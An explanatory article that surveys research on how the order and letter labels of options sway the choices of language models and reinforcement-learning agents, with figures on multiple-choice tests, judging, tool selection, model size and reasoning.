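# Ordering and labelling effects in the decisions of learned agents

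## What is an ordering artifact, and when is order a fair reason to choose?

An ordering artifact is a change in a decision caused by the order, numbering or labels of the items, when none of these carries information about which item is better. It appears in language models that answer multiple-choice questions, grade texts, shop or pick software tools, and in other learned systems that read their inputs as a numbered list. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) gave language models pairs of résumés of similar quality and asked for the stronger candidate, then asked again with the order reversed. Among the best résumés, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, tended to choose whichever came first.

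Order still affects newer models' verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same slot both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

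People show order effects too. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied 29,076 local elections in California, where a random draw decides the order of names on the ballot. Being listed first raised the chance of winning by just under 2.5 percentage points for white men and by almost nine for non-white women.

### What the systems take in and give out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a prompt (the text of the request) as a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. At a temperature setting of zero, the software nearly always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. When a prompt contains two candidates' résumés marked "A" and "B" and the model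 must answer with a letter, the decision depends on which of the two tokens gets the higher probability. The whole prompt is an input to that calculation, including the order of the résumés and the letter in front of each.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (say, the wear on ten machines), takes an action (service machine 4) and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, today usually a neural network. A standard network reads the observation as a row of numbers, so each machine needs a slot in the row, even if the machines are identical and somebody numbered them at random. *SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025), which studies teams of agents that learn to play games together, notes that *n* entities can appear in up to *n*! arrangements. Ten machines therefore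 allow up to 3,628,800 descriptions of the same situation. Index dependence is a difference in such a network's behaviour or training result that comes from the numbering alone.

### Place, label and content

Position bias is a tendency to choose the item in a certain place, whatever the item is. Label bias, which some papers call token bias, is a tendency to choose a certain label, such as "A" or "1", whichever item it marks. In an ordinary list "A" always comes first, so a model that answers "A" may be responding to the candidate, to the first place or to the letter. Comparing its answers across four layouts of the same two candidates can distinguish these three effects.

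| | X has "A", Y has "B" | X has "B", Y has "A" |
|---|---|---|
| X comes first | A. X, then B. Y | B. X, then A. Y |
| Y comes first | B. Y, then A. X | A. Y, then B. X |

The two rows differ only in which candidate comes first, and the two columns differ only in which candidate is labelled "A". A model that chooses by content picks the same candidate in all four cells. A model that always picks the first candidate chooses X in the top row and Y in the bottom row, while a model that always picks "A" chooses X in the left column and Y in the right column.

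The usual swap test repeats the question with the items reversed and the letters still in alphabetical order. It therefore compares only the top-left cell with the bottom-right one, where a preference for first place and a preference for "A" produce the same answers. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which moved the correct answers of a test on teaching through all four places, states that its method cannot separate the two. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, also keep the letters in alphabetical order, so the position bias they report on multiple-choice questions combines the effects of place and label. Opposite preferences can also cancel. A model that equally favours first place and the letter "B" would pass the swap test, yet it would pick X in the top-right cell and Y in the bottom-left.

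Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, tested letters and order separately on six models of the time. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, Google's Gemini Pro changed its answer on 19% of questions when only the letters were reversed, 32% when only the order was reversed (each letter moving with its content), and 36% when the contents moved under fixed letters. Order mattered more than letters in 17 of 18 comparisons for the three commercial models, but the open Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

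Later work confirms that an option's position affects models' choices independently of its label. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) numbered long lists of options backwards, so that late candidates had the small numbers, and the models still favoured the early places. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. When the options had letters, Llama models favoured "A" and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards "B". Without letters, the correct answer shifted towards first place across the models, so the letters had been weakening a tendency to put it near the top of the list.

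A model that does well on the swap test may do worse when only the letters or only the order changes. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose the same answer under ordinary swaps. On PreferenceBench, a set of paired answers to judge, the trained model did so for 87.2% of pairs. That fell to 62.8% when only the letters moved and 66.9% when only the order did. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the figures were 79.0% for letters alone and 45.5% for order alone.

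Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, removed the content by building 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random answers and an arbitrary "correct" one. Guessing scores 25%. The prompt also held five worked examples, and in most runs their correct answers were in the same position as the correct answer to the test question. With lettered options, all 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some passed 95%. They could beat chance only by using cues in the labels, positions and examples. When identical dashes replaced the letters and the model had to write out its answer, several models dropped close to 25%, though others stayed near 50%.

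### Invariance and equivariance

A permutation is a reordering of a list. Write *x* for the list, *P* for the permutation and *Px* for the reordered list. A rule *f* is permutation invariant if reordering the input leaves the output unchanged:

f(Px) = f(x)

It is permutation equivariant if reordering the input reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else:

f(Px) = P f(x)

*Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) sets out both properties for neural networks that take sets as input. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A rule adds up the numbers in each of two items, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and outputs 6, 15. Swapping the items changes the output to 15, 6, so the rule is equivariant. The grand total, 21, is invariant because it is the same in either order.

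Which property a system needs depends on its output. If it names one item ("hire X"), it should be invariant, meaning the name should not change when the list is reordered. If it gives each item a score or a share, each number should stay with its item. Suppose a portfolio policy receives bonds, gold and oil, in that order, and returns shares of 60, 30 and 10%. If the order changes to oil, gold and bonds, it should return 10, 30 and 60%. An invariant rule would still return 60, 30 and 10%, wrongly putting most of the money into oil because oil now comes first.

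*Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) describes the common design, which combines the two properties. Equivariant layers treat every element alike regardless of position, and a final symmetric step, such as a sum, pools the results into one invariant output. Scoring each candidate and choosing the one with the highest score follows the same design, as long as only one candidate has that score. An equivariant rule gives identical items identical scores, so if they share the highest score, something else has to break the tie.

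In practice, it is easy to compare letters when the test should compare content, and to let *P* move items that should stay fixed. A model that replies "A" to every layout is maximally biased, but its letters agree perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore translate each letter back into the content it stood for before they test for agreement. In the games that Park and colleagues study, an agent's data about itself keep a fixed slot and only the other entities change places, because "myself" and "another player" are not interchangeable.

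Under Li and colleagues' looser ideal, a model's average score over a whole dataset should stay about the same whatever the order. A model can meet this ideal and still change its answers to many individual questions, if the gains and losses in score roughly cancel.

### Settling a tie and overriding merit

When two candidates are equally good, something has to decide between them, and taking the first does the employer no harm. But if Y is better and the model picks X because X came first, the employer gets the weaker candidate and has no sign that anything went wrong. Yin and colleagues separate these two cases, which earlier studies had mostly not distinguished. In their invented example, option *a* is worth 5, option *b* is worth 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. With *a* first, *a* wins by 5.2 to 5.1. With *b* first, *b* wins by 5.3 to 5. At temperature zero, the model always picks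 whichever option is first, which looks exactly like indifference even though *b* is better.

A higher temperature can reveal the difference. In the example, it adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option. When listed first, *a* then wins 62.5% of the time and *b* wins 87.5%. Yin and colleagues call a preference fragile if the order hides it at temperature zero but it shows at a higher temperature, and robust if it holds in both orders at temperature zero. If the options are still even at the higher temperature, they call this indifference. In the example, first place can override merit only when the gap in merit is smaller than 0.2, so the loss on any one choice is small. The harm grows with the size of the boost and the number of close choices.

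They then tried it with wall colours for a child's room, on three models from 2024 and four levels of quality. At temperature zero, the model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations. At temperature one, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for one of the colours, so most of these apparent ties were not real. Chance alone would produce about one such result. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen colours close in quality, and "better" here means only what the model prefers, since there is no outside standard for the best paint.

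*Utility Engineering* (2025) takes a milder view of order effects, treating them as a learned way of expressing indifference when a model has to choose. In support, it reports that statistical models of a language model's preferences predict new choices better when they average over both orders, which turns "always the first" into a 50–50 split. It also finds that the effect is rarer in larger models. But averaging would produce the same split for the pair worth 5 and 5.1, so the result fits nearly equal options as well as exactly equal ones. Choosing by order loses nothing only when the options are exactly equal.

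Tool choices can be judged by an outside standard, which is whether the tool can do the job. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano choose between two tools based on their descriptions. When the descriptions were identical, the model picked the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. The gap was 47 points when the descriptions were equivalent but worded differently, and zero when one tool plainly did not cover the region or language the task needed. This fits the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reports that position bias is strongest when the options differ little in quality.

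But when the weaker tool had a numeric limit too low for the task and a description that included advertising praise, the same model favoured the second position by 71 points. Whether it picked the tool that could do the job therefore depended heavily on that tool's position. A difference in merit seems to protect a choice from order effects only if the model uses that difference.

Using position to break ties does not harm the person choosing, but it can harm the suppliers of the items. If the first of two identical tools is chosen 72 percentage points more often than the second, it gets about 86 of every 100 calls. If the order never changes, the second supplier loses that business permanently.

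### When order is evidence

Order is a fair reason to choose when the process that produced it depended on merit or meaning. If a search engine sorts by relevance, a high position is some evidence of a good match, so an agent that cannot tell the results apart has good reason to favour the top ones. That reason weakens if sellers paid for their places, and it no longer applies when the full descriptions show that the fourth result fits better.

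In other cases the order is part of the content. A rash that follows a drug suggests something different from a rash that precedes it, and a proof with its steps shuffled is no longer a proof. One input can have both meaningful and arbitrary order. An example is a table of daily returns with 60 rows for days and 20 columns for assets. Shuffling the rows destroys the history that a trading policy needs, but shuffling the columns changes nothing about the market, so the policy should give each asset the same share as before. Numbers can also carry information, as when machines are numbered by their position on a production line and the numbers 3 and 4 show that two machines are adjacent.

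The same position on a ballot can be informative under one ordering rule and uninformative under another. Freeder and colleagues note that first place signals rank where a ballot lists candidates by seniority, and strength where it lists them by past performance. According to MIT Election Lab's *ballot order effects*, California put incumbents first until 1975, then began ordering candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet. Before the change, voters could learn from the top line who held the office, but now they learn nothing about the candidate from it.

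A bare list usually doesn't show a model whether its order carries information about merit. The system's developer can resolve this by stating in the prompt how the list was produced, or by shuffling it first. After a random shuffle, an item's position carries no information about its merit, so any effect of position on the choice is an artifact.

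## How much does the order of options change a language model's answers?

Multiple-choice questions have known right answers, so the effect of option order can be measured as a change in test score. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, made one of the first systematic measurements of this effect. They tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. These covered commonsense (five options per question), algebra, chemistry and law (four each), and logic puzzles (three). For each question, they took the order that helped the model most and the order that hurt it most. The table compares the resulting scores with those for the usual order, in percent.

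| Questions | GPT-4, usual order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, usual order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 84.3 | 71.7 to 94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3 to 91.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 92.3 | 84.2 to 97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6 to 98.7 |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0 | 27.0 to 80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 to 72.0 |
| High-school chemistry | 71.9 | 48.3 to 90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3 to 82.8 |
| Professional law | 66.1 | 53.4 to 78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7 to 74.3 |

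These gaps are wider than simply shuffling a test would produce, because the best and worst orders are chosen separately for each question, using the answer key. Each gap is the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. A model that always answered "A" would score 100% with the best orders and 0% with the worst, but 25% on a test with evenly spread answers. Even so, the table shows that many of GPT-4's correct answers depended on a favourable order. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's algebra score still ranged from 34 to 78%.

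### Which answers change

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model finds two or three options about equally likely, and that position then decides the choice. For example, both models gave different answers in different orders to a question about what most items in shops are, even on sale, which had both "overpriced" and "expensive" as options. GPT-4's commonsense score stayed at 84% when the researchers removed all but the two most likely options, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing between those two. When asked whether more than one option was highly probable, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. That is weak evidence, because the paper gives no matching figure for the questions where order made no difference.

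*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks, asking each question once per rotation of its options so that each option appeared once in each position. Answers changed mostly where the two leading options had similar probabilities. When a question whose answer changed is compared with one whose answer did not, the first has the smaller gap between its top two probabilities about 85% of the time. The pattern held even among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so it does not merely reflect accuracy. Ok and colleagues leave open whether the model's uncertainty between options causes the changes.

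Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also found that position generally had the most influence when the model's two likeliest answers were at or near opposite ends of the list, and the least when they were next to each other. GPT-4 favoured its likeliest answer more when it came before the second likeliest, while InstructGPT did so when it came after. Placing just these two options for maximum effect reproduced between 20 and 72% of the full gap between the best and worst scores.

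When the researchers fixed the two leading options in adjacent positions and reordered only the rest, at most 38% of the gap remained. Part of that drop is automatic, since fixing two of four options leaves only two possible orders instead of 24. A majority vote over ten random orders raised InstructGPT's score on the logic puzzles by 8 points but left GPT-4's algebra and chemistry scores unchanged.

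A simpler measure is the share of questions whose answer changes at least once as the options rotate. Hanna and Feng (2026) measured this on 1,140 MMLU questions in *A, B, C, or Stable?*. The share was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. On grade-school science questions, which were easier for the models, it ranged from 6% to 30%. Claude Haiku 4.5's overall accuracy on MMLU was almost the same wherever the right answer was placed, because its gains and losses on individual questions nearly cancelled out.

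Newer large models show smaller effects on four-option tests. When Li and colleagues moved the right answers on MMLU through all four positions, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points, while the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B varied by 15.3.

### From five candidates to 640

A model may face many more than four options when it searches documents or assigns a diagnosis. *Overwhelmed by Choice* increased the number of candidates from 5 to 160, always with exactly one right answer. On 1,000 cases from HotpotQA, where the candidates are passages of text, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini.

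For a medical diagnosis task, the researchers added GPT-5.4 to the three open models and tested up to 640 candidates. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640, while the open models ended below 10%. Asking smaller models to reason step by step or criticise their own choice did not stop their accuracy from falling.

Accuracy would decline on a longer list even if order had no effect, because more candidates mean more chances for a wrong one to look good. The evidence for an ordering artifact comes from the positions of the chosen candidates. The right answers were spread evenly over the list, so each fifth of it should have received about 20% of the choices. With 160 candidates on the diagnosis task, the first fifth received 46% of Qwen3-30B's choices, 69% of Phi-4-mini's and 81% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A preference for small numbers cannot explain this, because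 the preference for early candidates remained when the list was numbered backward.

Another experiment varied only the position of the right answer. The researchers took a list of wrong candidates, noted which one the model scored highest, and inserted the right answer at different points. The model stuck with that wrong candidate more often when the right answer came later. Some stronger models did slightly better again when the right answer was near the very end.

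The paper describes this as early preferences that are hard for later candidates to overturn. That describes the outcome but doesn't establish how the model reaches it. The model outputs its choice only after processing the whole list, and the experiment doesn't show that it makes provisional decisions along the way.

Longer lists also reduced the margin by which the right candidate outscored the best wrong one. The study scored each candidate by the log-probability of the model giving that candidate's number as the answer. A positive margin means the right candidate scored highest. As the number of candidates on HotpotQA rose from 5 to 160, the average margin, adjusted for answer length, fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B and from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B.

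In the main analysis, most of the decline came from a lower score for the right answer, while the wrong candidates' scores stayed fairly stable. Spreading probability over more candidates would not alone produce this result, because if it lowered every score equally, the margin would stay the same. Position can also more easily change the answer when the margin is narrow. In Yin and colleagues' example, the boost for first place could override only a small difference in merit.

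Longer lists make longer prompts, so the researchers tested whether length alone could explain the decline by keeping the candidates fixed and adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, the average effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 6.4, depending on the model. On the diagnosis task, the models lost between 2.5 and 6.5 points on average, so length may account for some of the decline there.

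This control was milder than adding real candidates, though. A prompt with 160 candidates averaged about 14,400 tokens on HotpotQA and 18,600 on the diagnosis task. The added text was also explicitly described as irrelevant within the prompt, which probably made it easier to ignore than a plausible wrong diagnosis. A second control used longer wrong candidates, which raised the 160-candidate prompt from about 13,100 to 20,100 tokens. This did not consistently lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, whereas adding more candidates had.

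### Choosing in stages and shuffling

The same study tried to recover the lost accuracy by having the model pick a winner from each small group of candidates, then repeat the process with the winners until one remained. With groups of five, 160 candidates become 32, then 7, then 2, then 1, which takes 42 calls to the model. On HotpotQA with 160 candidates, this method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.5% to 71.0%. But a right answer eliminated early cannot return. Groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than smaller ones.

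The alternative, which the study calls aggregation, is to show the whole list in several shuffled orders. If different orders produce different winners, the model chooses among them in a final round, regardless of how often each one won. This method scored 76.5% in the same comparison and averaged 5.8 calls, far fewer than the staged method. It still took longer, 8.7 seconds per question against 6.0, because the software could run many of the staged method's small group comparisons at once.

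The paper reports a gain of roughly 20 points from both methods with 160 candidates, on HotpotQA and on the diagnosis task. The figure for shuffling is in doubt. When the researchers repeated shuffling with five sets of random orders, using the same model, task and list length, it averaged 54.4%, below the 57.5% the model scored in a single pass. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### When models write the questions

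A model that writes a multiple-choice question must also place the right answer among the options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* tested ten language models and five models that also accept images by having them write questions about school subjects, news articles and pictures. Besides the preferences for "A" and "B" described earlier, the study found that Gemini models favoured "B" and "C", and that nearly all models used "D" too rarely.

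One would have to move a third of the right answers in Gemini 3 Pro's school-subject questions to another letter to spread them evenly, compared with about 12% for the much smaller Mistral-7B. The imbalance also varied by subject, and in mathematics most models tended to put the right answer at "A".

The position of the right answer seems to be partly settled before the model writes the options. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier predicted this position better than chance from the activations for the question alone. The researchers then altered these activations in Llama-3.2-3B on 200 questions where the model had put the answer at "A". The best setting moved the answer to "B" in 22% of cases, compared with 8 to 10% for random changes of the same size. Some of the alterations also changed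 the question itself, so the position signal is not cleanly separate from the content.

A plain instruction to balance the answers made DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro almost perfectly balanced on the news and picture questions, but smaller models had trouble following it.

These habits affect the datasets that models write. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), GPT-4o put the right answer at "B" or "C" about 80% of the time in three sets of questions it had written. In *VietMed-MCQ* (2026), a model-written test of Vietnamese traditional medicine with about 3,200 questions, the right answer was "B" in 50.3% of cases and "D" in 7.2%, so always answering "B" would get half the questions right.

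Both projects corrected for this before testing models. The first asked every question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and the second shuffled the options. Otherwise, a model trained on the data could reduce its errors by learning that "B" is usually right.

### What the answer key does to a score

If a model always guesses the same letter, its score depends on how often that letter is correct. Suppose three models take a test of 100 four-option questions. Each answers 60 correctly in any option order and guesses on the other 40. One always guesses "B", one always guesses "D", and one spreads its guesses evenly across the four letters. The table gives their expected scores when each letter is correct equally often and when the correct letters are distributed as unevenly as in *VietMed-MCQ*, assuming that the 40 guessed questions have the same distribution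 as the other 60.

| Habit when guessing | Even key | Uneven key (50.3% B, 7.2% D) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "B" | 60 + 10 = 70 | 60 + 20.1 = 80.1 |
| Evenly spread | 60 + 10 = 70 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| Always "D" | 60 + 10 = 70 | 60 + 2.9 = 62.9 |

All three models can answer the same number of questions without guessing, but their highest and lowest scores are 17 points apart because the answer key is uneven. An uneven key can even rank a weaker model above a better one. A better model that could answer 70 questions without guessing, and spread its guesses evenly across the options on the other 30, would score 77.5 on average, less than the weaker model that always guesses "B".

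Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the four options for each question in an exam for Ukrainian judges but hid the question. A model that learned nothing from the options should have scored about 25%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it chose "A" 92% of the time, and "A" was right for 29% of the questions. To estimate the score that letter preferences alone would produce, Ovcharov multiplied the share of a model's answers at each letter by the share of right answers there and added the four results. For Llama 3.1 8B this gave 28.7%, so its letter preferences could account for almost all of its score without any recognition of right answers.

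A model can strongly favour one position and still use the content of the options. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the options for a sample of 400 questions, it got 12% right with every correct answer at "A" and 65% with every correct answer at "D". Its average over the four positions was 36%, clearly above the 25% expected by chance, so it was getting some information from the options. The effect of position is probably larger here than on an ordinary test, where the model can also use the question.

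Reordering the options lowered older models' accuracy even when the prompt included the question. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), moving every right answer on MMLU to "D" cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67.2% to 60.9%. *SCOPE* (2025) put the right answers in the position each model was least likely to choose. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by only 2 points.

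The order of options has little effect on a model's overall score when the right answers are spread evenly across the letters. The right answers in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* were spread about evenly, and the models' ordinary scores were close to their averages over all four placements of the right answer. Ok and colleagues show that moving all the right answers from one letter to another can shift a model's accuracy by no more than the share of questions on which its answer changes as the options rotate. If a model changes its answer on 20% of questions, its accuracy can shift by at most 20 points.

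When Li and colleagues added five worked examples to the MMLU prompt, the difference between the best and worst placement of the right answer grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. They suggest one possible cause is that the correct answers to five examples can't be spread evenly over four letters, but they did not test this separately.

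## Do larger models and longer reasoning remove the effect?

Larger models, and models that reason before they answer, usually depend less on the order of the options, but neither size nor reasoning removes the effect in every test. The broadest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested eight models on MMLU. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. The eight also include GPT-5.2, whose size OpenAI does not publish.

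Li and colleagues moved the right answers to about 14,000 questions through all four positions and measured the gap, Δ, between each model's best and worst scores:

Δ = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

A model that scores 85% when the right answers are at "A", 80% at "B" or "C", and 77% at "D" has a gap of 8 percentage points. The table gives the gaps for four kinds of prompt. The model either answered at once or reasoned step by step first, with or without five worked examples.

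| Model | At once | Step by step | At once, five examples | Step by step, five examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
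| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

### Model size

Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model significantly reduces position bias, but their table supports this mainly for the smallest model. The average gap drops from 20.7 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 5.4 at 8 billion, with no clear trend at larger sizes. Qwen3-32B has the lowest average gap, although it is far smaller than DeepSeek-V4.

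Some of the exceptions are large. When the models answered immediately, Qwen3-235B's gap was almost twice that of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4's was five times its predecessor's. GPT-5.2's gap was widest, at 8.1 points, when the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The same prompt brought the gap below 2 points in five of the other models.

Total parameter count is also an imperfect measure of size. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of them. Qwen3-32B had a smaller gap than Qwen3-30B with three of the four prompts, but comparing one pair of models can't show that the difference in architecture is the reason.

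The pattern was similar when the models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents. Li and colleagues put the right document in five positions. Averaged over four languages, the gap was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.2 for GPT-5.2 and between 3.2 and 4.1 for the other six. They cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the right document was in the middle. Most of the newer models still did better when the right document was near the beginning or the end.

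Larger models do not seem to be less biased when they write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that Qwen3-30B distributed the right answers among the letters much less evenly than the smaller Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length distributed them only slightly more evenly.

### Languages other than English

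Li and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test on translated questions, with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English, 4.1 in Spanish, 6.0 in both Arabic and Japanese, and 20.8 in Chinese. Its average gap across the four languages other than English was 9.2 points, the same as Qwen3-8B's.

Other models also had a large gap in one language and small gaps in others. Qwen3-32B's gap was 29.5 points in Arabic but below 4 in the other four languages, and Qwen3-30B's reached 27.5 in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4 was the only model with a gap below 4 points in all five languages.

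The translated tests used 1,425 questions per language, so chance could explain a gap of one or two points, but not a gap of 20 points. The paper doesn't explain why particular models do so badly in particular languages. A small gap in English is therefore weak evidence about how the same model behaves in another language.

### Reasoning on questions with a right answer

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the English prompt narrowed the gap for six of the eight models. The gap fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. It stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

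Developers train thinking models to write long reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues call such models nearly immune to position bias, but they tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode. Thinking narrowed the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4 had little gap even without thinking, and thinking lowered its accuracy, which the researchers attribute to overthinking simple questions.

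Among 65 questions from the document task on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking, the version without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38%. In another 28%, it had cited some documents but missed the most relevant one, and the remaining 34% had no clear explanation. This suggests that thinking helps partly by making the model compare what the documents say.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models the original and shuffled versions of 1,037 five-option questions from the American law school admission test. Each model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5, for instance, scored 98.8% on the original version and 98.7% on the shuffled one.

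Gains and losses can cancel, so it is more useful to count the questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. GPT-5 changed on 5 questions, Claude Opus 4 on 11, DeepSeek-R1 on 25 and QwQ-32B on 64 (6%). Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed on 308 (30%) and 259 (25%).

Ku attributes the small models' changes to chance because their gains and losses were almost equal. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that favours "C" will also gain about as many points as it loses if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters before and after the shuffle.

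Two other results support Ku's reading better. No model chose some letters significantly more often than others. And when Ku asked each question five times in the same order, the small models gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of the questions, which suggests that much of their inconsistency is unrelated to order.

The test does not show that reasoning made the large models stable, because Ku did not repeat the shuffle with thinking turned off. In that mode, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's fell from 97.9% to 95.4%. Also, when models get nearly everything right, position can decide the answer to only a few questions.

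*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without built-in reasoning. Both models judged pairs of answers that people had already ranked. On one of the four datasets, DeepSeek-V3 picked the answer that people preferred 93% of the time when it came second and 39% when it came first, compared with 85% and 60% for DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over the four datasets, the difference between the two positions was about 35 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1.

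DeepSeek-R1 favoured later options, which the paper stresses as a tendency of reasoning models, but the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 favoured them more. In the paper's other pair, reasoning reversed the preference. On the same dataset, Llama 3.3 70B did 25 points better when the preferred answer came first, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did 11 points better when that answer came second.

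### Reasoning on choices without a right answer

Reasoning had a different effect in Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, "A" and "B", each with an expected return and a measure of risk. Higher returns usually came with higher risk, so the choice depended on taste. The researchers then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

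log-odds of choosing A = α + κ (V_A − V_B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "A" divided by the probability of "B". *V*, the value of a portfolio to the model, is the portfolio's expected return in percentage points minus a penalty for risk. κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. The position term, α, is the advantage of "A" when the two values are equal. "A" always came first, so α combines position bias and label bias.

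Four small models did the task under two conditions, answering immediately in one and explaining their reasoning first in the other. Dividing α by κ gives the difference in value that position can override, which makes the two conditions easier to compare.

| Model | α, at once | α, after reasoning | α/κ, at once | α/κ, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
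| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

With reasoning, the position term grew in three models and changed sign in the fourth. For two portfolios of equal value, Llama-3.1-8B's term corresponds to choosing "A" 54% of the time when it answers immediately and 93% of the time after reasoning. Reasoning also raised κ in all four models, so their choices depended more on value. But the effect of position grew faster than the effect of value, so position could override a larger difference in value in every model.

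The change of sign in Qwen3-8B is limited evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the model's position term was already about −1.0 without reasoning when Buchanan and Foster gave it randomly selected pairs of portfolios. Its preference for "A" or "B" therefore depends on which portfolios it is given. They also don't report how many choices depended on position after reasoning, and all four models are small.

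In the reported results for seven open models that answered immediately, position mattered more when neither portfolio was clearly better. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, no model picked the same position in both orders in any of 1,260 comparisons. The models did so in 14% of comparisons when a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios had equal value by the model's own estimated preferences.

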